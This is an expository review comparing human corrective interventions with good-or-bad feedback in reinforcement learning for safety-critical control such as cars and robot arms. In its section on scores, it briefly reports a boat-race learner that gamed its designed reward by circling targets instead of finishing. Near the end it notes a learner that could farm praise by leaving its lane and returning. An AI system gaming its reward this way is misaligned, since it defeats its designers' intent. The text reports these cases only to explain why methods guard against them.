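# Corrective human interventions and good-or-bad feedback in reinforcement learning for safety-critical control

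## Two ways for a person to teach a controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the consequences, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Trial and error is dangerous in safety-critical control, which covers machines whose mistakes can injure people or wreck equipment, such as cars and robot arms. Researchers have therefore brought a person into the training loop. The person can score what the controller does, or interrupt it and show what it should have done. The two methods differ in how much the controller learns from each score or correction and in how many accidents happen during training.

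Suppose a car is learning to steer with a person on board, and it drifts towards the kerb. The person can press a button marked "bad" or turn a steering wheel that overrides the car's own steering. Pressing the button adds a "bad" label to the training data but doesn't stop the drift. Turning the wheel brings the car back into its lane and also provides a second or two of steering angles that the car can copy.

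The controller in training is the learner and the person is the teacher. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a car's position in its lane, its heading and its speed. An action is what the learner does next, such as setting a steering angle and a speed. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions from observed states. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Reward is the number the learner receives after each action. Because an action that looks harmless can cause trouble seconds later, many methods also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state, or from an action taken in a state. When the car is half a metre from the kerb and pointing at it, the reward may not have changed yet, but an accurate value estimate will already have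 dropped.

### Scores

Scalar feedback is a single number that judges behaviour without showing what the learner should have done. Sometimes a computer calculates this number at every step from a formula written by an engineer, called the designed reward. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives the simplest case, a grid maze where the learner gets minus one for every step and plus one for reaching the goal. In more complex tasks, the designer has to foresee every trade-off. The survey describes a boat race where the designer failed to do this. The learner got the most reward by hitting targets along the track, so it stopped heading for the finish.

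A person can supply the number instead. Good-or-bad feedback has two values and applies to an action or a short stretch of behaviour, like the button in the car. A success label also has two values, but the teacher gives it once for a whole attempt, based on whether the car got to the end of the road without touching anything. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as a map from a target to a number, which may be either −1 or 1, or may lie on a scale from 1 to 10. On that definition, the button and the success label differ only in the size of the target.

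Scores are easy to give because the teacher has to be able to judge the task, not do it, as Welte and Rayyes (2025) point out in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*. But it is hard to tell which action a score refers to, because people need time to react and their scores always refer to something in the past. If a car picks ten steering angles a second and the passenger takes half a second to respond, the car has taken five more actions by the time the passenger presses the button, and the learning method has to estimate which action the passenger scored as "bad".

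### Interventions and their three parts

An intervention is when the teacher stops or overrides the learner during execution. An emergency stop halts the machine without showing a better action. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider such a mechanism mandatory for every real-world application, though they do not think it makes a system safe by itself. A teacher can also block a particular action, leaving the learner or a fallback rule to choose another. With directional advice, the teacher indicates which way the action should change ("more to the left"). *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) notes that this gives a direction of improvement, not an optimal value. In a takeover, the teacher controls the machine for a while and then hands it back.

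The corrective action is the teacher's substitute, which can be a full action or only a direction. It need not be the only right answer. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) treats a correction as marking out a set of acceptable actions. This seems closer to how people drive, because someone who steers four degrees left would usually have accepted three or five.

A takeover provides more information than the other forms of feedback because it shows when the driver acted, which action the driver rejected, and which action replaced it. For example, a driver takes over at 40 centimetres from the kerb rather than at 80, while the controller is steering straight ahead, and steers four degrees to the left. Most differences between methods are in which of these three pieces of information they use.

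| Feedback | Timing | Rejected action | Replacement action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success label | none | none | none |
| "Bad" button | approximate, delayed | approximate | none |
| Emergency stop | yes | approximate | none |
| Blocked action | yes | exact | none, or a fixed fallback |
| Directional advice | yes | yes | direction only |
| Takeover | yes | yes | yes, at every step until handback |

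*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses the last two columns separately, assigning high values to what the human did and low values to the learner's actions that the human overrode. Welte and Rayyes describe other methods that ignore both columns and register only that an intervention happened. This makes some sense because a clumsy teacher may know that something is going wrong and still correct it badly.

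The "rejected action" is less reliable than the table suggests. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) observe in *MILE* that on a moving robot, the person has to decide before seeing the learner's next action. A driver who grabs the wheel is rejecting what they expected the car to do. If the car was about to steer left on its own and that was a good action, the log still records it as rejected.

### What silence means

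Most of the time the teacher does nothing, and a method has to decide how to read that. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the most explicit account. In their model the probability that a person steps in is

Φ( value of the person's own action − expected value of the learner's action − c ),

where c stands for the effort of intervening and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Take c = 1. If the person's action is worth exactly one unit more than what they expect from the learner, they intervene half the time. Make intervening more of a bother, c = 2, and the figure falls to about 16 per cent: in roughly five cases out of six the teacher lets a worse action pass. Stakes matter too. In their example a person is likelier to interrupt a robot arm rushing towards a glass jar than one rushing towards a plastic jar, so silence near the plastic jar is weak evidence that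 the movement was any good.

On this model, when a teacher doesn't intervene, it means the controller's behaviour is good enough given the effort of intervening, which is still useful feedback. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats both intervention and non-intervention as feedback, formalises them as constraints on the learner's value function, and reports that a car learned collision avoidance from scratch with about one minute of expert control. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method matched or beat five others in four simulated tasks after only 15 episodes. But the simulated teachers intervened according to the same formula that the method assumes, so the tests show how useful non-intervention is if the formula is right, and are much weaker evidence that people follow it.

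People probably don't always correct a controller when it makes a mistake. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that teachers give less feedback as a session goes on, and stop criticising once the learner seems to have grasped the task. A teacher may also be looking elsewhere, or may see the problem and not know how to fix it. Reaction time matters too. If a method treats the absence of a correction as approval, it will label the half second before the driver takes the wheel as good driving, even though the drift in that half second is why the driver intervened.

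A person's choice of intervention is also informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that a person who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it, which suggests that stopping was the more appropriate response.

### Who is driving

When a teacher can take over, the behaviour that the machine actually shows belongs to neither party. Let I equal 1 while the teacher is in control and 0 otherwise. Then

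behaviour policy = (1 − I) × learner's policy + I × teacher's policy.

Because I is always 0 or 1, one of the two has full control at each moment. The average of I over time is the intervention rate. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula and adds that the human and the learner get different information. The human sees the whole road, while the learner in that paper receives seven numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance to the next obstacle in each lane.

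The formula matters because the behaviour policy determines which states enter the training data. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from a person, sets I to 1 throughout. The teacher does all the driving, and the learner afterwards fits a policy that copies the teacher's actions. A good driver rarely comes near the kerb, so the data contain almost nothing about what to do there. Once the learner drives alone, a small error takes it slightly off the teacher's usual path, into states where it has seen fewer examples. It makes more errors there, which take it further off the path. This gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches by its own actions is called distribution shift.

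*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the learner can do than the expert. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, measured on the expert's own states. The learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The T is squared because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, with probability at most ε at each, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too, which adds at most T to the total cost. Some problems reach this bound, but in many tasks the gap is smaller.

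### DAgger

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy. The expert demonstrates the task and the learner copies, as before. Then the learner takes control, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. The dataset thus comes to include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, along with the correct action for each. Optionally, the expert takes control at each step with probability β, which shrinks from round to round, to keep a poor early policy from spending time in irrelevant states.

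With enough rounds, the excess cost of the best policy falls to about uTε plus a constant, so it grows linearly with the length of the task. The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a drive of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the cloning bound is 100 steps' worth of extra cost. If an expert can always bring the car back within five steps, the part of the DAgger bound that grows with task length is half a step's worth. This comparison slightly favours DAgger, because its ε refers to the states that all the intermediate policies visited, where matching the expert may be harder.

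The more serious limitation, which Ross and colleagues acknowledge, is that u grows in proportion to T in the worst case, and the advantage over cloning then disappears. The value of u stays small when the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, such as a drift towards a kerb. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the irreversible errors that make a task safety-critical, such as driving off a bridge or crushing the part that the robot was supposed to assemble.

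DAgger also requires a lot of work from a human expert. Welte and Rayyes say that the expert was usually another algorithm, because labelling every state is too much work for a person, at least in robotics.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

Kelly and colleagues had a different objection. Under DAgger, a partly trained learner drives much of the time while the human supplies corrections. The car never executes these corrections if β is zero, and executes only some of them if control is assigned at random, which the driver feels as a lag in the steering. People adapt to a lag, often by overcorrecting, and pilots have long been known to set aircraft oscillating this way. Switching between two policies can also be unstable even if each policy is stable on its own. Kelly and colleagues argue that random switching therefore endangers the car and degrades the driver's labels.

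Their alternative, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), lets the person control the switch I. The learner drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and returns control. In their test car, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and returned control with a button. The method records training labels only during these recoveries and adds them to an initial set of ordinary demonstrations. Of the three parts of an intervention, the policy learns only from the replacement action. The system uses the timing separately, logging how uncertain the learner was at each takeover to derive a threshold for risky states. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started outside rather than inside the region that the threshold marked as safe.

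Kelly and colleagues note in a footnote that the approach does not suit tasks in which the person cannot spot danger and react quickly. Welte and Rayyes add that a learner that sees only recoveries does not learn how to avoid trouble in the first place, although the initial demonstrations should help teach this.

### Two meanings of "safer"

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt a definition of safe reinforcement learning that covers safety during learning, deployment, or both. "Safer" can therefore mean fewer accidents during training or fewer accidents when the finished policy runs without the teacher. Papers easily switch between the two meanings.

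Kelly and colleagues argue that human-controlled switching makes training safer, but they mostly measure how well the trained policies drive. They trained three policies for a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles, then let each drive without corrections. Across 5,000 recorded samples per policy, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They caution that this is too little data for firm conclusions. A safety driver monitored the car at all times during training, but they report no count of accidents from that phase. The claim that human-controlled switching is safer for the people on board therefore rests on the argument about lag and authority, which is plausible. In simulation, DAgger's learning became erratic in later rounds, as random switching gave the learner more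 of the driving. Kelly and colleagues suspect that worsening labels were the cause, but they did not test that directly.

Making training safer can also make the trained controller less safe. Raising β in DAgger gives the human more control and so makes training safer, but at β = 1 the method becomes behavioural cloning, with the compounding errors that DAgger was meant to fix. A nervous teacher can cause the same problem in HG-DAgger. If the driver takes the wheel at the slightest drift, the car gets through training undamaged, but the data contain almost no recoveries from close to the kerb. The learner then has to make its first such recovery without a human to help.

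## The precision argument and the information in a correction

People who prefer corrective actions to scores usually argue that corrections are more precise. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) gives a short version of this argument: learning from an expert takes fewer samples than pure reinforcement learning, so a robot needs fewer risky or expensive trials.

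1. A score evaluates an action that the learner has already taken. A corrective action specifies what to do instead.
2. A learner that receives corrective actions therefore carries out fewer wrong actions before it finds the right one.
3. Safety-critical control tolerates few wrong actions.
4. Corrective actions are therefore both more useful to the learner and safer during training.

The first premise is nearly a definition, and few people would dispute the third. The second is a claim about quantities, which we can check with a small example.

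### Twenty steering positions

Suppose a steering wheel's range is divided into 20 cells, exactly one of which is correct for the car's current state, and the learner considers all 20 equally likely. Identifying the correct cell takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A driver who turns the wheel to the correct cell supplies all 4.3 bits at once.

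Now give the driver a button instead. The learner tries a cell and the driver presses "good" or "bad". Only one guess in 20 is right, so the verdict is nearly always "bad", which the learner could have predicted. On average the verdict is worth

−(1/20) log₂(1/20) − (19/20) log₂(19/20) ≈ 0.29 bits,

or about a fifteenth of the correction. A learner that never repeats a cell needs 10.5 guesses on average to find the right one, and the car carries out 9.5 wrong steering angles on the way.

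Directional advice is much closer to the correction than to the button in the number of guesses the learner needs. If the learner always guesses the middle of the remaining cells and the driver answers "further left" or "further right", each answer removes about half of them. The search takes 3.7 guesses on average and never more than 5. So the driver can spare the learner most of the wrong actions without knowing the exact angle.

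Adding 20 braking cells gives 400 combinations of steering and braking. Naming the right one takes 8.6 bits, twice as many as before, but a learner that gets one good-or-bad score for each combination needs about 200 guesses, nearly 20 times as many. Part of this increase arises because the score combines two judgements. If the driver scored steering and braking separately, the learner could search both at once and would need about 14 guesses.

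The example also assumes that the learner starts with no knowledge. If the learner instead already gives one cell a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19, a verdict on that cell provides a full bit, the most that any two-valued answer can provide, and a correction provides about 3.1 bits. The correction then provides about three times as much information as the verdict, down from fifteen times. The precision argument is therefore strongest at the start of training from scratch, and weaker for a learner that has already copied some demonstrations.

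### Continuous steering and an unsteady hand

Real steering angles are continuous, and nobody's hand is exact. Suppose the learner's uncertainty about the right angle follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s degrees, and the driver's angle misses the right one by a random error with a standard deviation of σ degrees. The correction then provides

½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits.

With s = 10 and an error of half a degree, this comes to 4.3 bits, the same as naming one cell in 20. An error of 2 degrees leaves about 2.4 bits, and an error of 10 degrees leaves half a bit, less than a reliable answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question gives. If a machine has several independent controls, the bits add up across them.

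Averaging four corrections in the same state halves the random error but doesn't reduce consistent error. If the driver always oversteers by two degrees, the learner will learn to do the same.

A correction also shows the learner which way to change every control at once, through the difference between its action and the teacher's. A score is a single number, so a learner that has only scores must try slightly different actions and compare the results. With one control, one extra trial shows which way to move it. For a robot arm with seven joints, the learner needs a baseline trial and seven more, one per joint, even if the scores contain no noise. Moving all the joints at random doesn't avoid this problem. In d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between a random move and the best direction averages 1/d, so with seven joints only about a seventh of the move's squared length lies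 along the best direction. A learned value function helps because it lets the learner reuse trials from similar states, but the learner still has to collect those trials first.

### How informativeness depends on the teacher

Human error in corrections matters more than the steering example suggests, because people are more reliable at some kinds of feedback than others. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using a standard model of human choice. In the model, a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is their rationality level. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high β the person almost always picks the best option.

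The number of options strongly affects how often a person picks the best one. If the best option is worth one unit more than any other, a person with β = 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time from two options, but only 12.5 per cent of the time from 20 steering cells. With 20 cells, a correction carries about 0.06 bits and a good-or-bad verdict with 73 per cent accuracy carries about 0.03, so the correction is only about twice as informative.

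Ghosal and colleagues built an environment in which the order reverses, so that a comparison can reveal more than a demonstration. The learner must infer what the person values from N possible concerns, each with two opposite versions. For each concern, a couple of extreme options distinguish sharply between the two versions, and a larger number of mild options distinguish weakly. The person may choose any option in a demonstration, but in a comparison must choose between two opposed extreme options selected by the learner. When β is low, the demonstrator often chooses one of the many mild options, which reveal little, whereas a comparison excludes them. However, the learner has only a 1 in N chance of asking about the concern that matters.

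For the values they plotted, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was below about 1, and less informative when it was above. That threshold is specific to the environment because β multiplies reward. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the same behaviour would correspond to a β of 0.1 instead of 1. The reversal is more general. Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, where the learner had to infer how much reward the person attached to each colour. They measured information gain as the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty about those rewards.

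The study tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but not corrective actions. In its model, a takeover is closest to a demonstration, because in both the person chooses from every available action in each state. The result therefore probably applies to takeovers by a clumsy driver. The study also measures information per query and ignores how long each query takes, which the paper lists as a limitation. In two seconds, a takeover may provide 20 steering angles, while scoring may provide one button press.

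They also found that a learner can trust its teacher too much. When a person makes a poor choice, the probability that the model gives to that choice under the person's true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a learner that assumes an expert becomes confident in the wrong conclusion. In one simulation, the demonstrator was short-sighted and fixated on the most intense moments. A learner that assumed β = 1 lost 37 per cent of the possible improvement over random behaviour, while one that first estimated β from feedback on known rewards lost 11 per cent. Ghosal and colleagues advise that it is better to underestimate the teacher when in doubt.

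### Corrections reduced to comparisons

Metz and colleagues compared six types of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and found that corrections did poorly. They used ten environments: six simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. Each dataset held 10,000 items, mostly segments of up to 50 steps. They learned a reward function from each type of feedback and trained a controller on it. In three environments, some types led to controllers as good as the expert. Results were much worse in others, such as a four-legged walker. Descriptive feedback, which assigns a reward to a group of similar states and actions, generally did best.

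In a pilot experiment with a simulated running robot, Metz and colleagues found that corrections were the weakest type of feedback. They also averaged the rewards learned from two types at a time, and every pair without corrections did better than either of its types alone.

This result is weaker evidence against the precision argument than it looks, because the method discarded most of what makes a correction precise. To produce a correction, Metz and colleagues returned the simulation to the start of a poor segment and let an expert policy act from there. They trained the reward function only to rank the expert's segment above the original, without using how much better it was, and they never used the expert's actions as targets to copy. The ratings were excellent because they came directly from the environment's true reward, which no human teacher can consult.

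They found only a weak relation between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the resulting controller performed. In the humanoid walking task, controllers came near the expert's level even though the learned rewards matched the true reward poorly. The feedback with the highest information gain, which reveals most about what the teacher wants, may therefore not produce the best controller.

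### What the theorems establish

Theoretical work generalises the steering example. *MobILE* (2021) compares learners that see an expert's actions with learners that see only the states the expert passes through. In a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, a learner that sees the actions can use behavioural cloning, and its shortfall from the expert after N samples is at most about H²√(S ln A / N). For a learner that sees only the states, there are problems in which the total shortfall over T rounds is at least of order √(AT), however much expert data it has.

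The second bound is relevant to the button because its proof uses a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of A options and receives only a score for it. The number of rounds needed to bring the average shortfall down to a fixed level grows in proportion to A, while the amount of expert data needed grows only with ln A. Going from 20 cells to 400 multiplies the number of rounds by 20 and the expert data by 2, as in the braking example.

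The gap is larger when the score comes late. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) constructs problems in which the number of attempts any reinforcement learning algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. With one recording of the states an expert visits, the number needed is proportional to the length. The paper cites earlier work for a similar gap when learners can ask an expert for the right action at any step.

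The exponential gap is between feedback at every step and a verdict at the end, and it favors both corrections and good-or-bad feedback over a success label. Imagine a maze with 30 forks, two ways to turn at each, and a reward at only one of the exits. There are about a billion routes, so a learner given only a success label at the end would need half a billion attempts on average. A teacher who names the right turn at every fork gets the learner out in one attempt. A teacher who can only say "bad" after a wrong turn would do nearly as well, because with two options "bad" means "take the other one", and the learner makes at most 30 wrong turns. How much better corrections are than good-or-bad feedback depends on the number of actions.

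Learning from corrections also requires a minimum amount of expert data. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists known lower bounds on the expert data that any imitation method needs. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the minimum grows as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall. If the expert's actions vary, it grows as 1/ε², so making the permitted shortfall ten times smaller multiplies the minimum by 100 instead of 10.

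*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a worst-case lower bound that holds even when the learner chooses the attempts in which it consults the expert. The theorem doesn't directly cover takeovers, where the person chooses when to intervene and already knows something is going wrong.

### One right action or many

The steering example assumed that only one of the 20 cells was right. If 5 are acceptable, the learner with the button needs 3.5 guesses on average instead of 10.5. The precision argument is much weaker when many actions are acceptable, as they are most of the time when driving down a wide, empty road.

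A method that takes each correction as the one right answer can also learn the wrong thing. *From Action Labels to Sets* addresses this by using sets of acceptable actions, each of which contains the teacher's action and excludes the learner's. One version of the set is a ball around the teacher's action, with a radius equal to a fixed fraction of the distance between the two actions. If the learner steers straight ahead, the driver steers four degrees left and the fraction is one half, the set runs from two to six degrees left. Suppose the learner later steers three degrees left in the same state and the driver corrects it to five. The new set runs from four to six degrees left. It lies entirely within the first set, so the overlap of the two is half as wide as the original range.

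For directional advice, the method uses a cone-shaped set of actions that opens in the direction the teacher indicated. "Further left" covers all larger angles to the left, so the learner doesn't have to guess how far the teacher meant. Training moves the policy's probability into these sets while keeping the new policy close to the current one, because a set may still contain bad actions.

As corrections accumulate in one state, the overlap between their sets of actions shrinks until it contains only acceptable actions, provided three conditions hold. The policy must keep some chance of choosing actions in the overlap. The teacher must have some chance of correcting any bad action. The set from every correction must contain at least one good action.

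The experiments compared the two kinds of set with an exact-target method, Diffusion Policy, and a ranking method adapted from proxy value propagation. Diffusion Policy is a network that generates actions by removing noise step by step, and it learned to reproduce the teacher's action. The ranking method learned only to prefer the teacher's action to the learner's. The success rates below are for Square, a simulated robot-arm task.

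| Teacher's feedback | Exact target | Ranking | Ball | Cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate action | 95.3% | 0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Action with random error | 0% | 0% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Action 45 degrees off in direction | 12.5% | 0% | 91.0% | 87.0% |
| Direction only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.0% |

With a perfect teacher, copying the exact action worked as well as any other method. With random errors it failed completely, although the errors were large, with a standard deviation about 70 per cent of the size of the correction. The result in the last row has a different cause, which is that the method must assume a small step, say half a degree to the left, to turn a direction into a target. Once the learner has improved to three degrees, the old target pulls it back. The ball fails for a similar reason, since a small ball around half a degree excludes the right answer at four degrees, which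 the cone includes.

Of the three readings that identify where good actions lie, the cone is the least specific, and it was the only one that worked in all four rows. But the ranking method, which extracts even less from each correction, failed throughout this task. It solved 44 per cent of trials in an easier pushing task with an accurate teacher. Less precision is therefore not better in itself, but it seems to matter that the method assumes no more precision than the teacher has.

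The teacher in these simulations was a program whose errors followed a formula. A test on a real robot arm used human corrections instead. The arm had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. On the ten hardest starting positions, the cone method succeeded eight times (80 per cent), while Diffusion Policy, trained on the same data, succeeded three times (30 per cent).

### From one state to the next

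The information a correction gives about one state is useful only if it carries over to others. A driver who steers four degrees left at 40 centimetres from the kerb gives no direct information about what to do at 60 centimetres in the rain. The convergence argument for action sets has the same limit. It assumes repeated corrections in one fixed state, but a moving robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so the method relies on the neural network to generalise.

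Rough feedback can sometimes cover more states than a precise correction. Schmittle and colleagues simulated a small car driving through houses, with a choice of 64 short paths at each step. They tested three kinds of feedback. The first named the best path, which carries up to 6 bits. The second gave a preference between the learner's path and a random one, which carries at most 1 bit. The third imitated spoken advice such as "avoid doors". In the house where the teacher wanted the car to avoid doors, all three brought the error close to zero within 5,000 steps. In the other two houses, all three levelled off at a similar error, which the researchers attribute to a simulated teacher that tolerated too much before correcting.

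The tie probably occurred because the car had very little to learn. Its policy was a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as the distance to doors and to the planned path, so every correction in one room also changed its behaviour in the others. A large neural network that learns from camera images isn't given such quantities, so it has more to learn.

Schmittle and colleagues' theory gives all types of feedback the same form of guarantee. After T steps, the total gap between the learner's actions and the teacher's preferred ones is at most of order √T / α. Here α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that the learner would close by choosing the action that the feedback favours most. The type of feedback affects the bound only through α. If a correction closes the whole gap and a preference closes a quarter of it, the bound for the preference is four times as large. But α can't be calculated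 in practice, as they note, so the bound can't be used to decide whether a particular driver should use the wheel or the button.

Even with a perfect teacher, a learner can't copy a decision that depends on information it doesn't receive. The driver in Kelly and colleagues' car, for example, may swerve for a child who isn't represented in the learner's seven numbers. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result, that access to an expert doesn't improve the learner's guarantees if the expert's policy lies outside the set of policies available to the learner. The expert in this theorem returns the value of an action, a very informative score, so the result doesn't directly cover replacement actions.

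### Judging without being able to perform

The precision argument assumes that the teacher can produce the right action, but often the teacher can only recognise it. Schmittle and colleagues cite a user study in which people's skill at assembling parts by hand had almost no correlation with their skill at guiding a robot arm through the same task.

Ghosal and colleagues deliberately created this situation in a study where seven people gave demonstrations through slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. The comparisons were close to optimal but the demonstrations were worse, and the learner did better when it estimated how reliable the demonstrations were. In the steering example, if a driver has β = 1 with the wheel and β = 10 with the button, the correction is worth 0.06 bits and the verdict 0.29, so the button is now almost five times as informative as the wheel.

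But corrections can be easier to give than full demonstrations. *From Action Labels to Sets* reports a robot that learned to catch a ball, a task too fast for people to demonstrate with the available equipment. The teacher occasionally gave directional advice for the arm or the gripper. By the end of training the robot always caught the ball within two attempts, and 40 per cent of the time on the first. In a pouring task, the teacher began with full corrections and switched to directional advice once the robot needed only small adjustments.

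### Consequences that a correction leaves out

Suppose a learner drives into a bend too fast, and the human driver grabs the wheel and steers hard to keep the car on the road. The learner copies the hard steering, but the mistake was the speed three seconds earlier. A low score for the whole drive would also cover the approach to the bend. It would not identify the speed as the cause, but the learner could work that out from the scores of many drives.

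For the same reason, corrections limit the learner to the teacher's idea of good driving. If the teacher habitually brakes too late, the corrections teach the learner to brake late. A score based on the outcome, such as whether the car stopped in time, doesn't depend on the teacher's technique, so it can favour actions the teacher would never have shown. Corrections given only to prevent crashes may also leave the task underspecified, because a learner that kept the car parked would never be corrected.

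Corrections also become rarer as the learner improves. *From Action Labels to Sets* acknowledges that its method depends on the learner's errors to trigger feedback and may do little for a policy that already performs well. It suggests adding scores to reinforce successful behaviour.

Taking fewer wrong actions does not necessarily make a system safer. Of the 9.5 wrong angles in the steering example, most might cause a wobble and one might put the car into a wall. Safety depends on whether someone prevents that one. A driver can do so with an emergency stop, which provides no replacement action. A driver who takes the wheel prevents the crash by controlling the car, whether or not the learner gains any information from the correction.

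## Approval buttons against directional advice: TAMER and COACH

In the steering example, the driver's button press referred to a known action and always meant the same thing. When a real person presses the button, the learner has to work out which action the person was judging and by what standard. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced one answer, TAMER, in 2009, and James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced another, COACH, in 2017. Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar had already used the name COACH for a different method, in which the person asks for more or less of an action instead of judging it.

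### TAMER: predicting approval

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. According to Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, it assumes that people respond quickly, so each button press refers to something recent, and that they consider future consequences when they judge. For example, a passenger who sees the car turn towards the kerb presses "bad" before it hits anything. Because the feedback already reflects later consequences, it is more like an action's long-term value than an ordinary reward.

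The method has four steps:

1. The learner acts, and the person presses a positive or a negative button. Several quick presses count as stronger feedback.
2. The system assigns the press to recent actions. If the learner acts slowly, the press can simply go to the last action. If it acts quickly, the system divides the press among several.
3. The system fits a model Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the person would approve of action a in state s.
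4. The learner takes the action with the highest predicted approval, and the cycle repeats.

The second step accounts for reaction time. A common setting spreads each press evenly over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. For a car that picks ten steering angles a second, that is about six angles, each of which gets a sixth of the press. If the car starts to steer badly and the passenger presses "bad" half a second later, the window covers three bad angles and the three good ones before them, so the good ones are penalized too. Over many presses this error partly averages out, because the bad steering keeps appearing in the window while the actions around it vary.

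In the fourth step, the learner considers only the approval it expects for its next action, rather than trying to maximize approval over time. This avoids a known problem in which a learner that tries to accumulate praise may find a loop that earns it repeatedly, such as leaving the lane to be praised for coming back.

### MacGlashan's COACH: praise relative to current behaviour

TAMER fits a single approval value to each action in each state, so it works best if the teacher's standards stay fixed. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether teachers' standards do stay fixed. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. The workers rated every move on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats). Each worker was told at the start that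 the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and its first two walks matched the description. On the third walk, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest route.

The first step of that detour received an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good. So people praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage function,

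A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the value of taking action a and then following the current policy, and V is the value of following the current policy from the start. Suppose that going straight on is worth 0, steering two degrees left is worth 6, and steering four degrees left is worth 10. If the car nearly always goes straight on, two degrees left has an advantage of about 6 and earns praise. Once the car has learned to steer four degrees left, the same two degrees has an advantage of about −4 and earns criticism. The advantage of the best action also falls to zero as the learner adopts it. That could explain why teachers give less feedback as training goes on, although they may also just get tired.

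The dog experiment fits this formula only partly. A dog that was alright and stayed alright had an advantage of zero, but it got the lowest average rating of the three. Perhaps its teachers were punishing it for not improving. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Telling people in advance how good their dog was may also have encouraged them to compare.

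MacGlashan's COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic method, one learned component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates whether each turned out better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the person:

change in policy = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here f is the person's feedback, α sets the step size, and the last term is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and the policy stays the same when the person gives no feedback.

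This method handles delay differently from TAMER. It applies each button press to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier and, with fading weight, to the actions before that. No single delay is correct for every case. MacGlashan and colleagues set it to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, in their robot test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the method to deep neural networks, reports that a delay of just over a second worked for its task and trainers.

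The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera and five possible actions. A co-author trained it using a game controller with buttons worth +1, −1 and +4. When the trainer pressed a ±1 button, the weight given to past actions halved in under half a second. With +4, an action from two minutes earlier kept about 70 per cent of its weight, so the trainer could use that button to reward a whole sequence.

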